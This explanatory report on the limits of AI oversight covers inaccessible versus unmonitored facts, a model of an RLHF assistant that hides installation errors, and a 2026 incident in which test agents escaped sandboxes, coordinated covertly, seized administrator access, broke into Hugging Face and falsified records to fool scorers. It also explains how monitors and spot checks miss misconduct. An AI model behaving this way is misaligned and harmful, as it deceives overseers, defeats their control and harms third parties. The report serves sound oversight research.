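# Parts of the world that AI oversight cannot reach and parts that nobody checks

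## The argument about hidden AI influence, and two ways a fact can go unchecked

AI oversight means checking what artificial intelligence systems do and correcting or stopping them when they do something wrong. The overseers are people and institutions together with their tools, such as a company's safety team reading logs, a government inspector, an engineer with a set of tests, and increasingly other AI systems that review AI work. They protect human control, which is people's lasting ability to correct or stop AI systems and to decide what happens next. No overseer sees everything, and one argument about AI risk is that AI systems might gain influence (money, access to computers, useful allies, knowledge that nobody else has) in the places overseers miss, while every result that people look at stays good. By the time the results turned bad, people might no longer be able to correct anything.

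The argument starts from the fact that developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour by hand. They set up a scoring rule, let the model produce answers or actions, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score has to come from something that a person or a program can check, such as whether the code ran, the customer clicked, or a human rater liked the answer. Two models that do equally well on everything the scorer checks therefore get the same score, even if one of them also copies passwords. Training can't favour one over the other, and neither can a buyer who later keeps whichever system delivers the best figures.

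Paul Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem, and Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) illustrated it with a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. Astronomers there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it learns to predict the sky very accurately. They then want it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can score its predictions against the sky, but they cannot score its explanations, because they do not know the laws of gravity. The best they can do is reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, which trains the model to sound plausible whether or not it is right. Christiano uses the term "instrumental policy" for the resulting behaviour of giving whatever answer will score best with the people training the model. A model following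 this policy tells the truth where people can check its answers and otherwise says whatever they find believable.

A commenter on Flint's post doubted that a model good at predicting the sky would contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers made decent predictions without them. The commenter may well be right about planets, but the scoring problem remains, because the astronomers could not tell a true explanation from a pleasing one, whatever the model contained.

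The damage goes beyond ignorance to influence once AI systems act for people as well as answer them, because an action can produce a visible gain and a hidden harm. Christiano's examples of such harms are leaking critical information, alienating an important ally and going into debt. A system trained on the gain alone will tend to make these trades, even without malice, and other parties can encourage them by hiding the harm. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a critical post on Overcoming Bias, quotes an earlier example of his about a voter called Bob. Someone can learn to win Bob's vote for a candidate by trying many pitches and keeping the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether the vote would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

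Christiano's recent statements are much more urgent. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of three public lectures, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes make a model cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control the Earth as humans do today, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. He adds that no quantitative model supports any number for this risk. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that risk assessment and governance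 are probably too immature to detect when things start to go badly wrong.

Some people who take the danger seriously don't think the worst outcome is inevitable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that an AI system might obtain its score and then seek no further control, or that people might notice the trouble while they could still reverse it. How likely people are to notice depends on both what they can check and what they actually check, which are easy to confuse.

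### Accessible information

Christiano's 2020 post opens with a model that predicts very well what a woman called Alice will say next. People can test the predictions by waiting for her to speak. To make them, the model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail, but it may have no way to report those thoughts, and people could not check the report if it did. Christiano calls such information inaccessible, and he defines two ways that information can be accessible.

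Information is accessible through direct checking if a person can check it with the help of other accessible information. It can also become accessible through transfer, when developers train a model to supply something they can check and the simplest model that does so also supplies something else correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. Let C(A) be everything people can check with the help of the information in A, and let T(A) be everything that the simplest model supplying the information in A also supplies correctly. The accessible set is the smallest A that contains both C(A) and T(A). It starts from what people can check without help and grows until neither route adds anything. Everything outside this set is inaccessible in Christiano's sense.

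Transfer must be correct to count, so a model that puts the weight of Neptune at 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible. This leaves a gap in the definition, because people who cannot check an answer also cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer. A fact could therefore meet the definition and still be of no use to them. Christiano calls transfer "kind of dicey" and does not know whether it works for long-term predictions. He expects it to fail for Alice's thoughts, because turning the model's internal representation into an intelligible description takes extra machinery that the simplest model for predicting her words would not need.

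He also says that the notion is a matter of degree, since some things are merely harder to check than others. A randomised experiment can test, allowing for chance, a claim about what Alice would do in some situation, but no experiment can test a claim about a situation that nobody can create. His post draws the line at whether anyone can test a claim even once during the whole of training. The Alignment Newsletter summarised the resulting difficulty by saying that developers only know how to train models on accessible information, but want models that use inaccessible information.

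Missing information does not amount to a danger by itself. Christiano names three conditions under which it would become one:

1. People care about inaccessible facts, so they cannot judge a plan by its accessible consequences alone.
2. Inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage, so that AI-run plans which exploit it beat human-run plans which cannot.
3. Some AI systems can use inaccessible facts to acquire influence, for instance in pursuit of a long-term goal that is itself accessible.

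Christiano thinks people clearly do care about things going well, rather than just about seeing smiling faces on a camera. They care about what happens inside heads and perhaps inside computers, and about places and times far from their own. For the third condition, he argues that training a system to promote human flourishing would require access to that particular quantity, whereas "danger just requires anything to be accessible", as long as more influence would help the system achieve its goal. Total reward over the next fifty years might be such a goal, if a model picked it up as a natural extension of total reward over the next fifty minutes. Christiano sets aside whether anyone would build such a system, deliberately or by accident. He concludes that if all three conditions hold, the problem is real, and the open question is how big it is.

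### Unmonitored facts and inaccessible facts

Christiano uses one word for both a bank balance that nobody has checked and Alice's private thoughts. An overseer could confirm the balance with a phone call, but could not confirm the thoughts that way. The following formulation, which is new to this report and not Christiano's, is meant to distinguish the two cases.

A measurement is any act whose result can differ when the world differs, such as a sensor reading, an audit, a log review, or an experiment. For a given overseer, let F be the set of feasible measurements, meaning those it could carry out by a given date with the resources available to it. Let D be the subset of F that the overseer actually makes. Suppose two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, are alike except that in w₂ an AI system has secretly opened a second bank account. Let m(w) be the result of measurement m in state w.

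- The difference is **monitored** if m(w₁) ≠ m(w₂) for at least one m in D.
- It is **unmonitored** if m(w₁) = m(w₂) for every m in D, but m(w₁) ≠ m(w₂) for at least one m in F.
- It is **inaccessible** if m(w₁) = m(w₂) for every m in F.

Since D lies inside F, every difference falls into exactly one of these classes. Real instruments are noisy, so m(w) is better read as the spread of results one would get than as a single number. Christiano's transfer route also fits this scheme. If a model transfers correctly, its answers vary with the fact, so consulting it is a measurement, though its users may have no way to know that.

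Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* gives the example of Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while cycling was cracking down on drugs. It later came out that he had been doping, with a sophisticated operation to conceal it. The checks in D gave the same results they would have given for a clean rider. Something outside D eventually gave a different result, so the fact was discoverable by the time it came out, if not earlier. Under the definitions, whether it was discoverable during the races is a separate question.

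That is because what belongs to F changes over time. In 1700 nobody in London could have learned within a week what had happened in Calcutta that morning, but today a newspaper can find out in minutes. Some measurements also become possible only when their results are no longer useful. The same Cold Takes post describes the "King Lear problem", which is that how someone behaves without power over you is poor evidence of how they will behave with it. An overseer could in principle find out whether an AI system would behave well in control of the world by putting it in control, but if it behaved badly, the overseer could not act on the result. That measurement is therefore not in F for an overseer who needs to know beforehand.

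F depends on the overseer as much as on the date. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reported that Christiano, in a press session before his lectures, predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI systems. An overseer with capable AI reviewers has a larger F than one without, provided the reviewers are honest. A reviewer that gives the all-clear whatever it finds adds nothing, because its result doesn't depend on the state of the world. Tampering has the same effect on ordinary instruments. A camera showing a recorded loop, for example, no longer measures the room. A capable enough adversary can therefore turn an unmonitored fact into an inaccessible one.

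A limited budget can make a fact inaccessible even when each piece of it could be checked. Suppose an auditor oversees 1,000 accounts and can afford to open 50 a year. She could open any one of them, so the contents of each are at worst unmonitored, but she can't open them all, and 950 go unopened every year. If the misconduct shows only when someone compares all 1,000 accounts, it is inaccessible on her budget because of the cost. With twenty times the money, it would be unmonitored until she looked.

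### Christiano's ten pairs, sorted

Christiano illustrates his idea with ten pairs of questions. The first question in each pair is a possible example of accessible information, and the second is a possible example of inaccessible information. The table sorts the second questions for an overseer that is a large company or public agency today, has money for a serious investigation, and faces no adversary able to forge everything it looks at.

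| What people can check | What they may want to know | A measurement that bears on it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice says | What she is thinking | Questions, experiments and brain scans, all partial | Largely inaccessible (technology) |
| A financial statement | How much money they really have | Withdrawing it; an auditor's enquiry at the bank | Unmonitored |
| Whether they are coughing | What their immune system is doing | Blood tests | Unmonitored |
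| How senators vote | The alliances and agreements behind the votes | Interviews, letters, testimony under oath | Unmonitored for the most part |
| What is on a computer screen | Whether someone has compromised the computer | Examining its disk and network traffic from a clean machine | Unmonitored |
| A company's market price | What its intellectual property is really worth | Offering it for sale or licence | Partly inaccessible (physics) |
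| Whether a machine breaks tomorrow | Whether a component has hidden damage | X-rays, ultrasound, taking it apart | Unmonitored |
| News from 5,000 miles away | What is actually happening there | Satellite images, a visit | Unmonitored |
| Whether an argument convinces | Whether it is correct | Proof-checking software, repeating the experiments | Unmonitored where such a check exists |
| What happens tomorrow | What happens in a year | Forecasts now, observation in a year | Largely inaccessible until then (physics) |

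Seven of the ten are wholly or mostly unmonitored, meaning that somebody could check them but is held back by the expense, the effort or not having thought of it. The other three can't be fully checked, each for a different reason. No existing instrument can read Alice's thoughts in any detail. A patent's value depends on future earnings, and a sale shows only what one buyer will pay today. Present conditions already settle some of next year's events, such as eclipses, but no measurement made now can distinguish between most of the ways the year could go.

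In the bank account example, Christiano anticipates the objection that the owner could simply check. He argues that a person can directly check only what they will see when they look at the statement, and the statement could be meaningless. What matters is who effectively controls the account and what would happen if its owner tried to spend the money. The owner can measure this by trying to spend it. But a small payment might clear where a large one would fail, so a cautious owner has to test with a sum that matters, and a really thorough test empties the account. "Measurable at a cost" can therefore mean anything from making a phone call to destroying the thing measured.

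This doesn't show that Christiano was mistaken. Several of his candidates for inaccessible information would count as accessible by his own cut-off, a single test at some point in training, but he offered them only as candidates. He was interested in training, where a developer needs scores for very large numbers of answers and cannot send a reporter 5,000 miles to grade each one. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI system has gained a particular foothold might need only one such trip.

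Sceptics of the argument about hidden influence can use both classes of unchecked fact to pose a dilemma. They would say that people can measure anything that affects them, and so can find and correct it, and that anything people cannot measure cannot affect them, and so cannot harm them. AI agents that ran for weeks with nobody watching are a test case for the first claim, and regions of space too distant for any signal to reach us are one for the second.

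## A software assistant that hides its errors

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical example of an AI assistant that can hide error messages while setting up a user's computer. The assistant has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The CUDA installation may fail, but adding `2>/dev/null` to the command throws away its error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. A person who sees only the log compares pairs of the assistant's attempts, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the assistant on those comparisons. The example is deliberately small, and in practice the same effect might occur in logs of several thousand lines.

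### What the rater sees and believes

In the model, a state is the situation at one moment, such as "drivers installed" or "CUDA failed, error suppressed", and a history s is a sequence of four states. Each state has a reward that represents what the rater really wants. The reward is 1 for installing the drivers, 10 for installing CUDA, −5 for a failed CUDA installation, and −(5 + r) for a failure with the error suppressed, where r measures how much the rater minds the concealment. The true return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the history.

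The assistant sees the state, while the rater sees only the log, O(s). Different histories can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess which one occurred. B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to history s after seeing log o. The belief matrix B contains these probabilities, with a row for each log and a column for each history. The table shows B for r = 1. The letter h stands for the rater's suspicion that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure.

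| Log | Possible histories (true return) | Rater's belief | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Stopped at once (0); tried CUDA without drivers and suppressed the error (−6) | 1 − h; h | −6h |
| CUDA error only | Tried CUDA without drivers (−5) | 1 | −5 |
| Drivers installed | Stopped there (1); tried CUDA and suppressed the error (−5) | 1 − h; h | 1 − 6h |
| Drivers installed, CUDA error | Tried CUDA openly and failed (−4) | 1 | −4 |
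| Both installed | Installed CUDA openly (11); installed it with errors suppressed (11) | Split between the two | 11 |

The last column is the average of the true returns, weighted by the rater's beliefs:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all histories s′.

The rater tends to prefer the log with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the gap is large. The probability of choosing s over t is σ(β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β sets how consistent the rater is. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything that happened, so it treats the apparent return as the true one. Given unlimited comparisons, it trains the assistant to maximise the apparent return.

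### When hiding the failure earns more

Suppose the drivers are in place and CUDA has failed. An open failure earns an apparent return of −4. A suppressed failure earns 1 − h(5 + r), which is higher whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A rater who is 80 per cent sure that silence means a concealed failure still scores the silent log at −3.8, higher than the honest error message. This rater never believes that CUDA was installed, but prefers the silent log because of the remaining 20 per cent chance that the assistant left CUDA alone, which would have been fine. The threshold is lower for raters who mind concealment more, and at r = 5 it is one half.

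Training chooses between policies (rules for how to act), so the average over successes and failures is what matters. The next table assumes that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that r = 1.

| Policy | True average return | Apparent, h = 0.5 | Apparent, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

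At h = 0.5, training moves the assistant from the open policy to the suppressing one, which raises its score from 3.5 to 4.5 but lowers its real value to the user from 3.5 to 3. The only outcome that reaches the training process here is the rater's estimate, which improves as the real result gets worse. This weakens the good-results reply, the view that hidden AI behaviour does not matter as long as outcomes stay good. The user will notice the missing software when a program first needs it, but by then the rating has already shaped the assistant, unless somebody goes back and corrects it.

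More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, trying loses more on average than it gains, and the assistant should install the drivers and stop. But stopping produces the same log as a concealed failure. Suppose the success rate is 10 per cent and the rater is suspicious, with h = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so training favours the open attempt, which will probably fail but will leave an error message showing that nothing was concealed. A trusting rater would have trained the same assistant to suppress errors instead. Lang and colleagues prove that for any success rate between zero and one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy.

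### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two ways of going wrong have names. For any history, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Averaging over the histories a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors, and comparing them with those of a reference policy gives the definitions:

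- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a larger overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher apparent return.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a smaller underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower true return.

Suppressing the CUDA error is deceptive inflation, and openly making the doomed attempt is overjustification. A doctoral student also overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work when fifteen minutes would have been enough. The supervisor is better informed but has no time left to discuss what to do next. Neither definition mentions intent, so an assistant can engage in deceptive inflation without planning to deceive anyone.

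For standard RLHF, the main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the rater compares logs by the rule above, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest apparent return. If that policy is not truly optimal, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly optimal policy with a lower apparent return.

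For any policy, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return. The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have either a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the optimal policy.

So the theorem is close to an accounting identity. A worse policy can win only if the rater's errors shift in its favour, and the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens or how much true return is lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality in which the shift in the rater's error must be at least as large as the loss in true return. In the table above, at h = 0.5, the shift is 1.5 and the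 loss is 0.5.

The rater's mistake also depends on h not changing. If the assistant suppresses every error, a log that stops after the drivers always means a concealed failure. A rater who knew this would set h to 1, and the apparent return of suppression would fall to its true value of 3. In general, a rater who knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it gives correct ratings on average, even without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because raters do not know the policy they are judging.

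### What the ratings cannot reveal

Including what the rater saw and believed in the training process helps, because the process no longer treats the apparent return as the true one. The improvement is limited by what Lang and colleagues call ambiguity. The true returns affect the rater's comparisons only through their averages under the rater's beliefs. If a change G′ to the returns averages to zero for every log (B·G′ = 0), raters with returns G and G + G′ would make identical comparisons, and they could not be distinguished by any number of ratings. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes that could come from assigning some reward to each state, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns.

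In the CUDA example, a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the command suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees that message thinks suppression is as likely as not. Both kinds of success have a true value of 10, but training could assign 20 to a success with suppression and 0 to one without. The average is still 10, so the rater's comparisons would be the same, but the assistant would have a strong incentive to suppress errors. This could happen even if the training process had a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

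If the rater sees a log that lists each command next to its output, each of the eight histories produces a different log, so the rater knows which one occurred and B becomes the identity matrix. The only change with B·G′ = 0 is then zero, so the ambiguity disappears and apparent return equals true return. Restoring only the error text would not be enough, because a successful installation produces no error and the rater still couldn't see whether the command suppressed errors. Adding only a list of commands would be enough in this example, because a successful installation always prints a message, so silence after an install command means failure.

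The ambiguity comes from which observations the rater happens to make. The suppressed error would be inaccessible only if the ambiguity remained after every feasible measurement, but a command history is easy to print, so the error was merely unmonitored. The more-sensors reply, that people can close any gap in oversight by adding a sensor or an experiment, is right about this case. A missing CUDA installation does not threaten human control either. The case matters because the same comparisons would reward an assistant for hiding something more serious if the log also omitted it.

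### The 2024 experiments

Lang and colleagues tested their predictions on a simulated rater, with no people or language models involved. They fitted a reward to the rater's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories and then computed the best policy for that reward, ten times per setting. Besides the CUDA task, they used one that involved installing the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy's default installation prints nothing when it succeeds, and a verbose option prints a long log, which the rater disfavors.

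Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four tabulated settings. In the CUDA task, it suppressed errors when success rate and suspicion were both 0.5. When the success rate was 0.1 and suspicion was 0.9, it made a pointless attempt with errors left visible. In the NumPy task, when the rater was 90 per cent inclined to read silence as success, the assistant quit after installing Python and still got most of the credit for installing NumPy. When the rater was only 10 per cent inclined to do so, it produced an unwanted verbose log.

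Supplying the rater's true beliefs to the training process led to the optimal policy in three of the four settings. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA settings. The assistant kept suppressing errors in the first, and the researchers attributed the good result in the other to luck. The solid evidence for the repair therefore comes from the NumPy task, where the rater's beliefs and comparisons together leave no ambiguity. In a wider sweep of standard RLHF, the switch from suppression to open installation came exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts, though the NumPy predictions failed in four cases. These results confirm the arithmetic, but because the rater was simulated, they don't show how often real assistants conceal errors.

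### Modelling the rater since 2024

Using the repair on a real assistant would require writing down the rater's beliefs about every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features, the few properties a person actually thinks about. In one example, a simulated robot hand hovers in front of a ball, and a rater watching a video approves because they think the hand has grasped it. If the training process takes the rater's belief into account, it can attribute the approval to grasping and stop rewarding hovering.

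They generalise the ambiguity to features and show that it vanishes if weighted sums of the rater's beliefs about the available observations can reconstruct the features of every possible history. They also show that a broader model can replace an exact model of the rater if it can represent every set of values that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the work is purely theoretical. They also note that a better log would not solve every problem, because a person may see every line of an attempted proof and still be unable to judge whether it is correct.

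An assistant that conceals information may still have good aims. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes give them less information than it could. For example, someone who makes more mistakes when shown everything may decide better with less. If the person knows the assistant's policy, the missing information makes them less certain but does not bias their beliefs. This is a reason to judge an assistant by its whole policy, since it might suppress a single message either to reduce clutter or to hide an error.

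By 2026 some research had moved away from modelling the rater. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner has the incomplete view. Li and colleagues argue that hand-written beliefs do not carry over to open-ended tasks, and they train a second AI model as a monitor instead. The monitor reads the full record of what the assistant did and writes a critique, which a fixed verifier checks against the record. The monitor gains a point for exposing a real deception, gets nothing for correctly reporting none, and loses a point for a false accusation or a missed deception. The assistant receives a penalty for each deception the verifier confirms. In the CUDA example at h = 0.5, suppression has an apparent advantage of 1 and conceals a failure in half of all runs, so a penalty of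 more than 2 per concealed failure would outweigh that advantage.

Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium of this game has an honest assistant and an accurate monitor. The result still holds when the verifier's errors are smaller than half a point, if the penalty is adjusted to suit. In experiments on models with four to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, their method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0 per cent at reducing deception in a role-playing task. Counting only successes without deception, it beat them by 15.3 per cent on a search task and 39.8 per cent on a shopping task. The gains held when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. Like the command history, the method works because the monitor reads what the rater had skipped, but it offers no protection against anything missing from the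 record.

Like the imaginary assistant, real coding agents misreport their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies of agents that claimed actions they had not performed and successes they had not achieved. One of those studies recommends tying an agent's status reports to command traces, file changes and direct checks of the machine.

Agents fail to report many errors because they don't notice them. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent's command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a website in the wrong place, and no sign of trouble appeared until step 23. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a test of coding agents on programs that grow in stages, agents overlooked their earlier errors in 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed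 in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of those. An overseer who relies on the agent's own summary will miss most such errors, even when a complete log exists.

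## AI agents that nobody was watching

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents left records of nearly everything they did, including their own written reasoning, yet OpenAI did not connect the agents with the break-in until nine days after it began. The incident is a good test of the traces reply, the argument that whatever affects people leaves traces, so people will notice it. For weeks, the people who could have read the agents' traces either did not look at them or did not see what they meant.

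### Ten weeks of signals

OpenAI described the agents' test, ExploitGym, in a technical report published in August. Its 898 tasks measure whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. A research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release was responsible for most of what followed.

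The test includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some may be impossible. Stuck agents looked for other ways to score and found each other through a server that the sandboxes fetched software from. On 12 May an agent in a training run had left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

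OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
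| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought down the shared server | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the server; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

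Staff saw part of the problem three times before the break-in. On 27 June they identified the message board, but OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know of it, or grasp its significance, when the server was rebuilt a week later. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

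Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out the security signals that matter. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It learned that they were OpenAI's on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

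### What investigators rebuilt

Once people looked, they could reconstruct most of what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. More than 50 had arrived within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments that agents gave one another.

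OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find answers to the test. METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce passing answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days trying to disguise their cheating and managed to falsify small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

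OpenAI also went back through millions of records from training and testing. In one training run behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised messaging rose sharply. Some of this behaviour earned reward. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got hold of the original, copied it and received a positive score. The scorer registered only that the answer was correct, not how the agent had obtained it, much as the rater in the CUDA example saw only a clean log.

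Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, which would usually have taken the company days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model it could run on its own machines. Without such a model, the company would have learned much less from the logs that week.

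METR's team could not read all the transcripts, each of which was extremely long, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The data for the reconstruction was also missing a small part of the activity. The team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, an average of roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring has to cost far less than this kind of deep investigation after the fact.

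Nearly everything these investigators found had been unmonitored, in the sense used earlier, and very little had been inaccessible. The more-sensors reply is strong here, since OpenAI mostly needed to read what it already stored. The traces reply is weaker, because the existence of a trace doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. These agents were also easier to catch than a careful adversary would be. They wrote openly about cheating and generated so much traffic that a server failed. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders.

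Hugging Face noticed within days, and people then regained control quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The lasting damage to human control appears to have been small, which supports the traces reply. But on 19 July, agents running on a different model had found access keys that the earlier agents left behind, and had used them to regain administrator control. The expectation that people will notice eventually is therefore less reassuring, because the next system can use whatever they have missed.

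### The arithmetic of spot checks

No company can have people read everything its agents write, so much oversight relies on samples. Let q be the coverage, meaning the share of events that somebody checks, and let d be the recognition rate, meaning the chance that a check recognises a bad event as bad. The chance of catching any one bad act is then qd, and the chance of missing it is 1 − qd. If an AI system commits k bad acts, and the checks on them are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − qd) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

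1 − (1 − qd)^k.

| Coverage q | Recognition rate d | 1 act | 10 acts | 100 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same result for different reasons. An unmonitored area has q = 0, which an overseer can fix by starting to look. In an inaccessible area, every feasible check has d = 0, so raising the coverage does not help. An overseer who sees only that no alarms have gone off cannot tell whether the area is unmonitored, inaccessible, or free of problems.

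Spot checks work well against frequent misconduct, and misconduct was frequent in the July incident. With 1,200 agents on the message board, a perfect reader sampling 1 per cent of the transcripts would almost certainly have come across at least one of those agents. Even a 0.1 per cent sample would have had about a 70 per cent chance of including one. In the first few hours, though, when only about 50 agents had joined, the chance would have been 39 per cent with a 1 per cent sample and 92 per cent with a 5 per cent sample.

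These figures hold only if the reader understands what it is looking at. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff looked and correctly worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but did not judge this serious enough to stop the run. The failure was in their judgement, and more coverage would not have helped unless it had also changed that judgement.

The formula also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often untrue. Suppose there is an even chance that an AI reviewer always recognises a certain kind of misconduct and an even chance that it never does. Its recognition rate averages 50 per cent, as in the fourth row of the table. If it reviews every one of 100 such acts, the chance of catching at least one is still only 50 per cent, because it catches either all of them or none. Overseers can reduce this problem by using reviewers that fail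 in different ways, but not by running the same reviewer again.

### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a much larger monitoring system. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on the document, the company acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running during the July tests, including the one that went wrong. Before then, OpenAI had focused such monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents.

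The new system has four layers, and each uses more computing power on fewer cases than the one before. Lightweight classifiers first scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags something, an AI investigator reconstructs the case from the full history. In sensitive settings, a final automated stage then compares the transcript with network logs and decides whether to alert a person.

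NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the system also passes on a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity as a check on the classifiers. If the classifiers always miss some kind of misconduct but the later layers always recognise it, the table's 5 per cent row applies, so a single act has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of a hundred acts is 99 per cent. The most advanced training runs and all internal coding traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer.

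Diario TI reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which was released after the incident. OpenAI also monitors most work by somewhat less capable models. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring across most internal and external uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

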